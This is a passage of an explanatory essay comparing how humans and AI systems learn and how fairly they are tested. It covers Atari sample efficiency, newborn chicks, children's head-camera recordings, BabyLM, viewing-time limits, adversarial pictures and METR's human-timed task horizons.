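Some programs now learn Atari games with about as much practice as DeepMind's tester had. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that plays each game for roughly two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean 2.43. It still has trouble with games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore for a long time. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to get diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training.

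Both programs learn to predict what will happen next in a game and then practise on their own predictions. A program with two hours of real play can therefore have had far more simulated play, and one of the essay's readers objects that leaving this out misleads people about how the program learned. For a robot that wears out or a car that can crash, the amount of real practice matters more. To compare how people and programs learn, we would need to know the amounts of both real and simulated practice, but nobody can count how many moves a person imagines.

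Learning a game quickly doesn't make a program robust to changes in it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took programs trained on 200 million frames of one game and tested them on altered versions. Most of the changes, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross, should have made the games easier. Every type of program did worse on average, though one called IMPALA stayed above the expert human baseline. The study also tested 128 people, who practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and coped far better with the changes. But the researchers define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower human scores, so the comparison favours people by design. The players also had experience from outside the game, such as crossing real roads, which the programs lacked.

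Programs that do bring outside knowledge to a game can lose its benefit in the same way as people. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes a program that learns with help from a vision-language model, which is already trained on pictures and text and picks out the moments most worth learning from. The study adapted Dubey and colleagues' method by changing only the pictures this model saw. When keys looked like lava, or abstract patterns replaced all the objects, the program learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The game and the program's own view of it had not changed, so the loss must have come from the model picking less useful moments.

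### How much of the difference comes from the past?

How fast someone learns a game reflects both the learner and their past. Hiding familiar clues measures how much part of that past helped in one game. It doesn't show whether people learned or inherited the assumptions behind those clues, or how fast a person would learn with no past at all. Even with all the visual clues about objects hidden, players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key usually moves them left. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity and randomly reassigned keys, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

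In the small game with the robot and the princess, the program needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did. With the new textures, it still needed about 600 times as many, so the clues that the textures hid explain a factor of about two. If hiding every visual clue slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the program would still need about 120 times as many inputs. The remaining gap could come from the knowledge people kept, a better way of learning, or both.

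Using the same experiment to compare brittleness gives an odd result. People count as brittle because they took much longer to play even though the route to the goal never changed, while the program was robust to three of the four changes it faced. But the program was robust only because it had never used the clues that the researchers removed, and it was far slower than people on every version that both played.

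## What happens when learners get the same experience?

Hiding the clues in a game removes only a small part of what people know. In experience matching, researchers instead give two learners the same relevant exposure before comparing them, so any remaining difference must have another cause. They have tried this with newly hatched chicks, recordings from cameras worn on children's heads, a limited number of words, and new tasks that both people and networks learn in the laboratory.

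### Apes and children

Comparisons of apes with children have the same problem. Young children often do better than captive apes at social tasks, such as following a pointing finger to hidden food. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such results don't establish a difference between species, because the two groups also grew up differently. The children come from Western homes, where adults have pointed things out to them since they were babies, while most of the apes have had little such contact. The tests often differ too. An ape may have to respond through the bars of a cage, while a child sits in an open room with a parent nearby.

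To separate the effects of species and upbringing, researchers would need to compare apes and children, with some of each raised like captive apes and others raised like children. Nobody can raise children like captive apes, but a few apes have grown up in close communication with people. Lyn, Russell and Hopkins (2010) found that these apes understood people's informative gestures better than apes with an ordinary captive upbringing. Both groups were apes, so a difference between apes and humans can't explain that result.

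Tomasello and Call had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2008, when the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that captive apes represent their species poorly because their surroundings are so unstimulating. They replied that nobody had shown captivity to harm the abilities in question, and that contact with people, if anything, helps apes in tests like these. This reasonably answers the claim that captivity has damaged the apes. But they also grant that upbringing affects the scores, and an ape that knows its keepers well still hasn't had a child's practice with pointing.

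A person and a neural network also differ in how they are built and in the experience they learn from. Researchers can easily change what a network is trained on, and with a few animals they can also control nearly everything the animal sees.

### Chicks in an empty room

Chickens can walk and look after themselves from their first day, so Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University can raise them without a parent and control what they see. In one experiment, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other an unfamiliar one, and cameras recorded where the chick spent its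 time. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range of views and from 11 new ones.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. They recorded what a virtual chick would see as it moved around, and trained networks from random starting values on 10,000 of these images, without labels. Networks trained with five different learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on new views, where guessing gives 50%. Those that learned from the order of the images also tended to do well and badly on the same views as the chicks. Wood originally concluded that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects from any angle. He and his colleagues now think a general ability to learn from images over time is enough.

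The match was incomplete. To get these scores, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network, using labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of views. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the unfamiliar object before the test. With labelled pictures from only one range, the scores were lower but still above chance. The researchers also measured, without using labels, how accurately each network could reconstruct a picture of each object. Most of the networks did better with the familiar object, as expected if they recognised it.

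The amount of experience is also hard to match. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, which makes about 3 million images in its first week. Their networks saw at most 80,000 different images, but went through them 100 times, or 8 million in total. As with the children in Bern, which learner had more experience depends on the unit we count.

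A second experiment from the same laboratory had the opposite result. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks that had spent five days with one rotating object, always in front of the same background. "My object" and "my object in front of this background" therefore both fitted everything the chicks had seen, just as both hypotheses in the red pixel example fitted every training picture. The chicks still recognised the object in front of new backgrounds.

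The artificial agents had simple virtual bodies, moved around the chamber themselves, and received a reward that grew with the share of their view that the object filled. Almost all of them learned to approach the object, but none chose it over a second object more often than chance when both appeared in front of new backgrounds, or both in front of the familiar one. The agents did no better with larger networks, a form of memory, a filter that responds to motion as the retina does, or ten times as much training. Some agents also failed despite having visual systems already trained on large image collections. Parts of these systems did separate the object from the background, so the agents may have failed to learn which of the available features to use.

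This is better evidence for human-like robustness in a living brain than most comparisons with people, because the chicks cannot have seen the new backgrounds before. Garimella and colleagues suspect that chicks use motion to separate objects from backgrounds. If so, the chicks' advantage would come from a useful inductive bias. But the study tested a limited set of agents from 2024, and the laboratory's later work on shape did not repeat the background test. Wood describes the research programme in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* and reports that models develop the same object recognition skills as chicks, but does not mention that the agents failed this test.

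Chicks raised this narrowly also have limits. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes three experiments in which each chick grew up seeing a single object, either with normal surfaces or as a line drawing. The chicks recognised the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings of the same objects. People recognise line drawings easily, but they have also seen far more things than these chicks had.

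### Recordings from a child's head

Researchers can't fully control what a child experiences, so they record part of an ordinary childhood and train a model on it. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of SAYCam footage from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The researchers paired video frames with transcripts of the speech heard at the time. The model learned to place matching frames and words close together in its internal representation and to keep mismatched pairs apart.

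The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the same child's videos. It picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the pairs of words and frames before training, the score dropped to 26.7%, so the model had learned from the match between words and scenes. CLIP, trained on far more pictures, scored 66.7%. But when the test used photographs of objects on a white background, the child-trained model got only 34.7% right. The photographs came from a different source and covered more categories, so the lower score reflects both a distribution shift and a harder set of words.

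The study shows that a general learning method can pick up some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. It can't show whether the child was more or less brittle than the model, because nobody tested the child on the same pictures. A toddler who knows "ball" from home may recognise a ball in a catalogue at once.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake used more footage but no words. They trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, recorded over two years. The best of these networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network across a range of visual tasks. Video from two other children gave very similar results.

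Long and colleagues (2024) then published *The BabyView dataset*, whose first release had 493 hours of sharper video from children between six months and five years old. Models trained on it improved with more footage but did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially at visual tasks. These results don't show that children learn better from the same data, because even this collection, drawn from many families, contains only a small sample of what the children saw.

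These recordings also differ from what a child receives. A head camera shows roughly what is in front of the child, but not where the child is looking or how a ball feels. The transcripts give the model separate written words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The children also chose what to pick up and whom to approach, but the model only received the resulting video. Garimella and colleagues add that such recordings leave out important experience from the first months or years of life. Because of these gaps, we can learn more from a model's success than from its failure. Success shows that the recordings contain enough information for what the model learned, whereas a model that fails may have needed the missing 99%.

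### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge matches the number of words children hear, not the experience of one child. Its limits of 10 million and 100 million words are based on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023). At those rates, a child would take about one and a half to five years to hear 10 million words and at least 14 years to hear 100 million, so the limits only roughly match what any particular child hears.

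Models can learn a lot from small amounts of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round, in 2023, outperformed the organisers' own models and even Llama 2, a much larger model trained on vastly more data. Adding pictures to the text was less successful. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that using visual information effectively remained a significant challenge, although one might expect pictures to help a model trained on as few words as a child hears.

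Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared several of these models and related ones. Models trained on a realistic amount and kind of data still generally did worse than people on tests of syntax, and training on text that resembles what children hear had mixed effects on their scores. The researchers take this as a sign that models and children learn in importantly different ways.

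The models' training text is often not much like the language a child hears either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the text in the first round came from sources that the organisers considered plausible for a child. The rest included material such as Wikipedia. In the second round, 58% of the official collection was transcribed speech, but entrants could add their own text. Bazin and colleagues calculate that the winner's training data contained about 19% transcribed speech and 10% speech to children. The winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no speech to children at all.

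Models can train on the same text repeatedly, so they can process more words than the budget suggests. The first two rounds did not limit the number of passes. The organisers argued that people can also return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for treating memory as equivalent to another pass through the data. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model on the larger track can process a billion words. The rules still don't limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

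The test itself may favour the models. It usually consists of minimal pairs, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, whereas people can reject "the cats sleeps" without seeing the alternative. Researchers also can't learn much about brittleness from these scores unless they compare them with scores on sentences that differ from the training text in a known way.

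The 2026 BabyLM round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The track will show whether methods that suit English also work in other languages, but Bazin and colleagues note that the Dutch collection contains very little speech.

### New tasks for both learners

In a laboratory, researchers can choose every example of a new task and how often each one appears. They then know the learner's training distribution and can say exactly which test items come from outside it. A person's training distribution is almost never known outside the laboratory.

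In *Extrapolation: The sine qua non for abstraction in function learning* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), participants saw a quantity, predicted a second quantity that depended on it, and then saw the right answer. The relationship was either a straight line or one of two curves. During training, the first quantity stayed in the middle of its scale, roughly between 30 and 70 out of 100. The test included values between the ones people had practised, as well as values above and below the training range.

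People did well between the trained values. Outside the range, they usually continued in the right direction but not exactly along the curve, and they were most accurate when the relationship was a straight line. A simple network that linked inputs to outputs by similarity also did well between the trained values. Outside them, it kept giving answers close to the last one it had learned. The researchers proposed that people recall the nearest example and continue from it in a straight line:

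answer = nearest learned output + slope × distance from the nearest learned input

Suppose someone has learned that 60 goes with 120 and 70 goes with 140. The slope between these points is 2, so for an input of 90 the rule gives 140 + 2 × 20 = 180. The similarity network would output about 140.

The values above 70 were clearly outside the training distribution of this task. But people's preference for straight lines must have come from outside the task, because they did not learn it from examples on a curve. Adults have often paid twice as much for two of something. The network had no such experience, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people extrapolate better because of how they learn or because of what they already know. Modern networks can also extrapolate straight lines if their design or training gives them an inductive bias towards straight lines.

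*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) varied the order in which people saw training examples. Participants looked at pictures of trees and learned by trial and error which ones would grow well in each of two gardens. The number of leaves mattered in one garden, and the number of branches mattered in the other. Some participants practised one garden for 200 trials and then the other for 200. For others, the two gardens were mixed in random order. Everyone then took the same test, in which the gardens appeared in an unpredictable order.

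People who had practised one garden at a time did better on this test than people who had mixed practice, even though the mixed practice was more like the test. Standard networks trained on the same examples in the same order did worse after practising one garden at a time. They largely forgot the first garden when they learned the second, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Some of this difference depended on earlier experience. People who tended to organise the trees by leaves and branches before training benefited most from practising one garden at a time. A network forgot less when the researchers first let it learn from unlabelled pictures of the trees. This gives the machine a little of what people bring to the task, which is a useful alternative to removing people's knowledge. Russin and colleagues later found in *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in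 Neural Networks* that large language models can also benefit from grouped examples when the examples are in the prompt and the model's connection strengths stay fixed. The disadvantage found in 2018 therefore applies to one way of learning, not to neural networks in general.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and a neural network on instructions made of invented words. One word might stand for a red circle and another for "repeat this three times". Twenty-five people studied 14 short instructions and the correct result of each, then tried to carry out 10 new ones that combined the words differently. They got 80.7% right. A network that saw the same 14 examples got 82.4%.

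Lake and Baroni had already trained the network on a long series of similar tasks, each with new meanings for the words, to teach it how to combine instructions. People had no practice with these tasks, but they had spoken a language for years. Both learners therefore received the same examples after very different preparation. Current language models would have even more relevant preparation, since their training text is full of instructions.

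Another of Lake and Baroni's experiments shows that people bring assumptions to a new task. Twenty-nine participants had to respond to invented instructions without having seen any examples, so the task could not have taught them how to interpret the instructions. Seventeen of them still followed the same three assumptions throughout: each word always means one thing, different words mean different things, and the results appear in the same order as the words.

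As Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) observe in *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, researchers can wipe a computer's memory before each new series of examples, but to test people who haven't practised, they need new participants each time. What those participants learned years earlier can still make a puzzle easy or hard, even if nobody has seen it before. In one kind of puzzle the paper describes, people must find what distinguishes the shapes on the left from those on the right. More than 95% succeeded when the answer was triangles and circles, and 76% when it was threes and fours, but only 36% when the shapes on one side were narrower in the middle. Bier and colleagues think the first two were easier because people already had concepts and words for them.

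### What no design has equated

Four differences between living learners and models remain in all of these designs: body, goals, order of experience and inherited structure.

Two learners in the same room can receive different training data because their bodies differ, for example in their eyes. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained networks on video from cameras worn by adults. Networks trained on the unaltered colour video grouped objects by colour. When the researchers passed the same video through a simple artificial retina, which kept colour only in a small central area, all but the smallest network learned to group objects by shape.

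A learner's goals affect which parts of its experience are worth learning. The virtual chicks earned a reward for keeping their object large in view. Real chicks also need food, water and warmth, and Garimella and colleagues suggest that these needs shape what the chicks learn. Goals also differ in language learning, where a language model predicts words and a child often uses them to get something.

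Flesch and colleagues matched the order of examples within their task, but no experiment has matched the order of everything the learners had experienced before it. Order can matter a great deal. When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the simulated views from a chick's chamber, their networks no longer learned to group objects by shape. But Bazin and colleagues report that sorting the text from simple to complex has not consistently helped in the BabyLM Challenge.

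Some of a learner's ability can come from inherited structure rather than experience. In the 2024 experiment with simulated chicks, an untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1% on new views once it had the labelled classifier, compared with 60.1% for an untrained 10-layer network. In the 2025 work, convolutional networks learned about shape even when the virtual chick could not move its head or walk smoothly, while transformers mostly failed. In real chicks, spontaneous activity in the retina shapes the visual system before hatching. Such differences matter more when the training set is smaller. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model gets only as much language as a child does, its inductive bias largely determines what it learns, so researchers would need independent reasons to think that this bias resembles a person's.

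## How do time limits change the result?

Two learners with the same experience can still get different amounts of time in a test. This can be the time the picture or text is available, the time the person or model may think about it, or the time they have to get used to new conditions. Experiments often change more than one of these at once. For example, showing a person a picture for longer also gives them more time to think about it, while a standard image network does the same amount of work however long the picture stays up.

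### Pictures that fool people at a glance

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The change to a picture is usually small enough that people still recognise the object easily. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such pictures also fool people who have hardly any time to look.

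Researchers altered photographs to make ten neural networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They then showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and had them choose between two answers. A rapid series of random patterns, called a mask, followed each picture.

The alterations might have caused mistakes simply by making the pictures harder to see, so the researchers added two controls. In one, they turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped alteration hardly affected two networks that had not been used to create the alterations. In the other control, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane with an alteration that made networks answer "dog". They chose the networks' answer more often than chance would predict, but only when they answered quickly.

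When the right answer was available, most people made more mistakes with the altered pictures. The table shows how many people did worse with these pictures than with the originals, and how many did worse with them than with pictures that had the upside-down alterations. Some people took part in more than one group.

| Pictures | People | Worse than with originals | Worse than with upside-down alterations |
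|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

People are vulnerable to these alterations, but less so than networks. The alterations fooled the two uninvolved networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while people did no worse than with the control in about a third of the cases in the last column. The experiment also provides little evidence about how more viewing time would have changed the result. The researchers judged that the alterations would not fool someone with unlimited time, but they tested this only with an email survey of 13 participants.

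### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied the viewing time in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They used computer-generated pictures of 51 objects, such as a guitar, a cannon and a watch, either upright or rotated into an unusual position. People and models had to choose between two names for each object. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask, but they had unlimited time to answer. Everyone then repeated the test with no limit on viewing time, and took two seconds per picture on average.

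The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. When they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they recognised rotated objects about as badly as the image networks did. People were still less brittle, because the short display had also made upright objects harder for them to recognise. Rotation lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the networks' by 33.

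The condition without a time limit also differed from the others in having no mask, showing the two names from the start, and using pictures that participants had already seen briefly. The two short displays did not differ in these ways, and showing the pictures for 110 milliseconds longer raised accuracy on rotated objects by almost 19 points. The choice of pictures also favoured people somewhat, because another network had failed on nearly half of the rotated ones. But even on the remaining rotated pictures, the image networks averaged 80%, while people with unlimited time got nearly all of them right.

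Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people with unlimited time, so by 2024 unusual poses were no longer a weakness of every model. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a model that reads the two names can use them to reconsider the picture, as a person can. Gemini may also have trained on more rotated objects, or on the test objects themselves, which were available online. The models in the table are now several generations old, so the successors of GPT-4o and Claude may not share their failures.

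More time might also have helped people in the earlier tests with distorted pictures, where they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds (the 2021 comparison) or 300 milliseconds (Bern). Too little time is less likely to explain the models' lead on LAION-C, where students had 2.5 seconds.

### A glimpse and a single pass

A standard image network is feedforward: each layer passes its results to the next, and nothing flows back. It takes as many steps to process a rotated cannon as an upright one. The brain has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, but they take time to have an effect. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that visual information mostly travels forward for about the first 80 milliseconds, before feedback begins to contribute. A mask disrupts this feedback. Participants who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds therefore had little time to process it, even though they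 had unlimited time to answer.

With extra time, people could collect more detail from the picture, let feedback fill in missing parts, or move their eyes from one part of the object to another. Eye movements and exchanges with other brain regions probably take at least 150 milliseconds to begin, so they can't explain most of the improvement between the two short displays.

A glimpse is therefore closer to a single pass through a network than a considered judgment is, but not equivalent to it. People who saw the rotated objects for 40 milliseconds made different mistakes from image networks. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people could tell from the overall shape that it couldn't be one. People had trouble with a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, probably from its fine pattern.

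Language models have changed the comparison because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write takes another pass through the network, so a hard question can get more computation than an easy one. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure what models can do without written reasoning. It reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was just over three minutes.

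Models have much longer horizons when they can use written reasoning and tools. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so we can't use them to calculate how much reasoning helps. But it is clearly wrong to compare a model that reasons at length with a person who gets only a glimpse.

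### Seconds, steps or money?

If both the person and the model may take time to think, we have to decide how much thinking counts as equal. Equal seconds are easy to measure, but a model's speed depends on the computer it runs on, so a faster chip would let the same model do more in the same time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the organisation's results, reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

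Giving people and networks the same number of computing steps would avoid this problem, but we don't know what to count as a step in a person. In a network, we can count layers, passes or tokens. The first 80 milliseconds of vision in the brain may roughly correspond to one pass, but an hour of thought has no similar equivalent.

Comparing a person and a model at equal cost makes sense for an employer deciding which to use. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assumed that an expert costs $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of the models' successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what the expert would have, so at equal cost the models could have done much more work. The extra work might not have helped, because most of the models stopped improving well before they reached their spending limit. The comparison also leaves out the cost of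 the person's education and most of the cost of the model's training.

Another approach, which requires no common unit, is to test people and models under several time limits and see where each stops improving. On the rotated objects, people levelled off at about 99%, while the image networks stayed at 67% because they cannot use extra time. The score at which performance levels off is a better guide to competence than a score from a single time limit, provided the longest limit was long enough for scores to level off.

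### Getting used to an upside-down world

Having extra seconds to look at a picture is very different from living with a change for days. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, to find out whether he could get used to it. *Movement as a Somaesthetic Source of Subjectivity* describes a later experiment in which people wore goggles that swapped left and right. The goggles disturbed their perception at first, but eventually what they saw agreed again with what they felt, and moving around helped.

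It is disputed whether people in such experiments really see normally again or only learn to act correctly. *The contralateral organization of the human nervous system* (Zukauskis) claims that visual perception does not change at all, even after several days. The paper is weak evidence because it uses this claim to support a highly speculative theory of the universe. Either way, people can learn to get around. A tester would call them brittle in the first hour but might call them robust after they had adapted.

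Experiments with upside-down pictures usually measure only how people perform at first. In *Flipping the world upside down* (Beitner, Helbing and colleagues, 2023), people searched for objects in virtual rooms less efficiently when the rooms were upside down. We can't tell from this how well they would search after a week in such a room.

Longer exposure can change the effect of inversion. In *Modulation of biological motion perception in humans by gravity*, volunteers spent 45 days in bed with their heads tilted down. People normally perceive body movements better when the figure is upright. Near the end of the bed rest, this advantage had shrunk, because the volunteers had improved with upside-down figures and stayed about the same with upright ones. Ten days after they got up, the advantage had partly returned. The evidence for the improvement is not strong, since the change from the day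 before the bed rest narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. But it suggests that even people's familiar difficulty with upside-down figures isn't fixed.

A language model whose weights (connection strengths) stay fixed during a test can still adapt within its context, the text and pictures available in the current session. If the context includes earlier examples from a test, the model can use them for the next one. Unlike a goggle wearer, the model loses what it has picked up when the session ends, unless someone saves it or trains the model further. It also can't damage its old skills by adapting this way, whereas practice on the reversed bicycle made some riders worse at normal cycling.

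A comparison should therefore state how much each side had adapted. We could compare first attempts, or performance after the same number of examples, which a model would have to receive in its context. We could also compare people after days of practice with a model after further training. Comparing a person who has worn goggles for a week with a model that has just received its first upside-down picture would be misleading. Comparisons can also favor the model unfairly. The networks that beat people on one kind of noise in 2018 had been trained on that noise, while the people had met it only during the test.

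Reporting scores separately for the first and last trials of a test would show how much people improved during it, though practice trials before the test can hide some of this improvement.

### Whose two hours?

At work, getting used to new conditions includes learning how a project is organised, and this affects one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR uses time horizons to state what models can do, so the scale depends on how long the tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues estimate a model's chance of success with this formula:

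p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time that people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. Only the ratio of h to t matters, so if METR had timed people who needed twice as long for every task, every model's horizon would have doubled without any change in what the models could do.

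METR mostly timed contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software or related fields. They knew their profession but not the particular project. To test how much this unfamiliarity matters, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own code bases to both contractors and the code's maintainers.

| Problem | Maintainer, minutes | Contractor, minutes | Ratio | Extra minutes |
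|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 |
| Change to a statistical method | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Another small problem | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their solution to the statistical problem still needed changes. Three models from 2024 did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. Adding comments to ten files was the simplest problem for the maintainers, yet the models failed at it in all 30 attempts. The contractors had trouble because they often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled to work within a large code base.

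METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. At the ratios Kwa and colleagues found, a maintainer could do the same task in about 7 to 24 minutes. But those ratios probably overstate the maintainer's advantage on METR's usual tasks, which need much less knowledge of a particular project.

The ratio may also be smaller for longer tasks. In all four cases the contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the project than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. If contractors needed about 80 extra minutes on every task, one that took them eight hours would take a maintainer six hours and 40 minutes. Four problems are too few to establish this, and a large project may take much longer to understand. Kwa and colleagues report no contractor time for the longest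 problem, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

A second comparison supports this. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors, who lacked that background, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. They took between two and three hours on two problems estimated at one to four hours, which is within the estimate. So a lack of background seems to lengthen short tasks the most.

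This would make weak models look better than they are, because they succeed mainly on short tasks, and would make progress look slower. The horizons of models from late 2023 and 2024 doubled about every 70 days on the SWE-bench estimates, while those of 2024 models doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the difference in human timing may partly explain the gap.

Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for models. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. This may be because contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on the shorter tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

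The contractors' failures affect the scale too, because METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. By METR's formula, the contractors had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure too low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. The figure measures the contractors' performance under those conditions rather than their competence.

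The best models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include some that are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

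Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had already relied on estimates for most of the longer tasks in its earlier collection. Anyone estimating the length of a month-long task has to decide whether to assume a newcomer or someone who already knows the project. That distinction becomes less clear as tasks get longer, because a new employee needs roughly a month to learn the job.

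## How do instructions, practice and tools change the result?

Even with equal time, a person and a model can take different tests. The children in Bern heard a story about spilled salt and pepper that explained why the pictures looked odd, while the networks got no explanation. One side may also get practice trials, a fixed list of answers or somewhere to keep notes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) proposes handling such differences as psychologists do when they compare adults with infants or animals.

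These psychologists try not to mistake a poor performance for a lack of competence. Babies may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. In one study, babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at a supported one, which suggests that they expected the unsupported object to fall. Allowing for a physical limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

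### Three guidelines for a fair comparison

Firestone's guidelines are to limit machines like humans, to limit humans like machines, and to align the task to each of them.

Research on adversarial pictures gives an example of limiting machines. People often can't see the alterations that fool a network, but this may not mean that the two process pictures very differently, because some alterations are too small to appear on an ordinary screen and the eye blurs others. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of their networks, so the alterations that misled people at a glance were ones that could survive the blurring.

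Zhou and Firestone (2019) restricted people's answers in the way a network's answers are restricted. They used pictures that look like meaningless noise to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. One network labeled a pattern of vertical bars a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the bars, but the network can only output labels from its list. Zhou and Firestone therefore asked people to choose between the network's label and one or more others drawn at random from the list, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than chance. The brief displays in the viewing-time experiments limit people in a similar way.

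This makes the network's answer look less bizarre, but it doesn't mean that people see a crossword puzzle, because anyone who notices straight lines can rule out a bagel. A harder test would have people choose from all the network's labels, or from those most similar to its answer.

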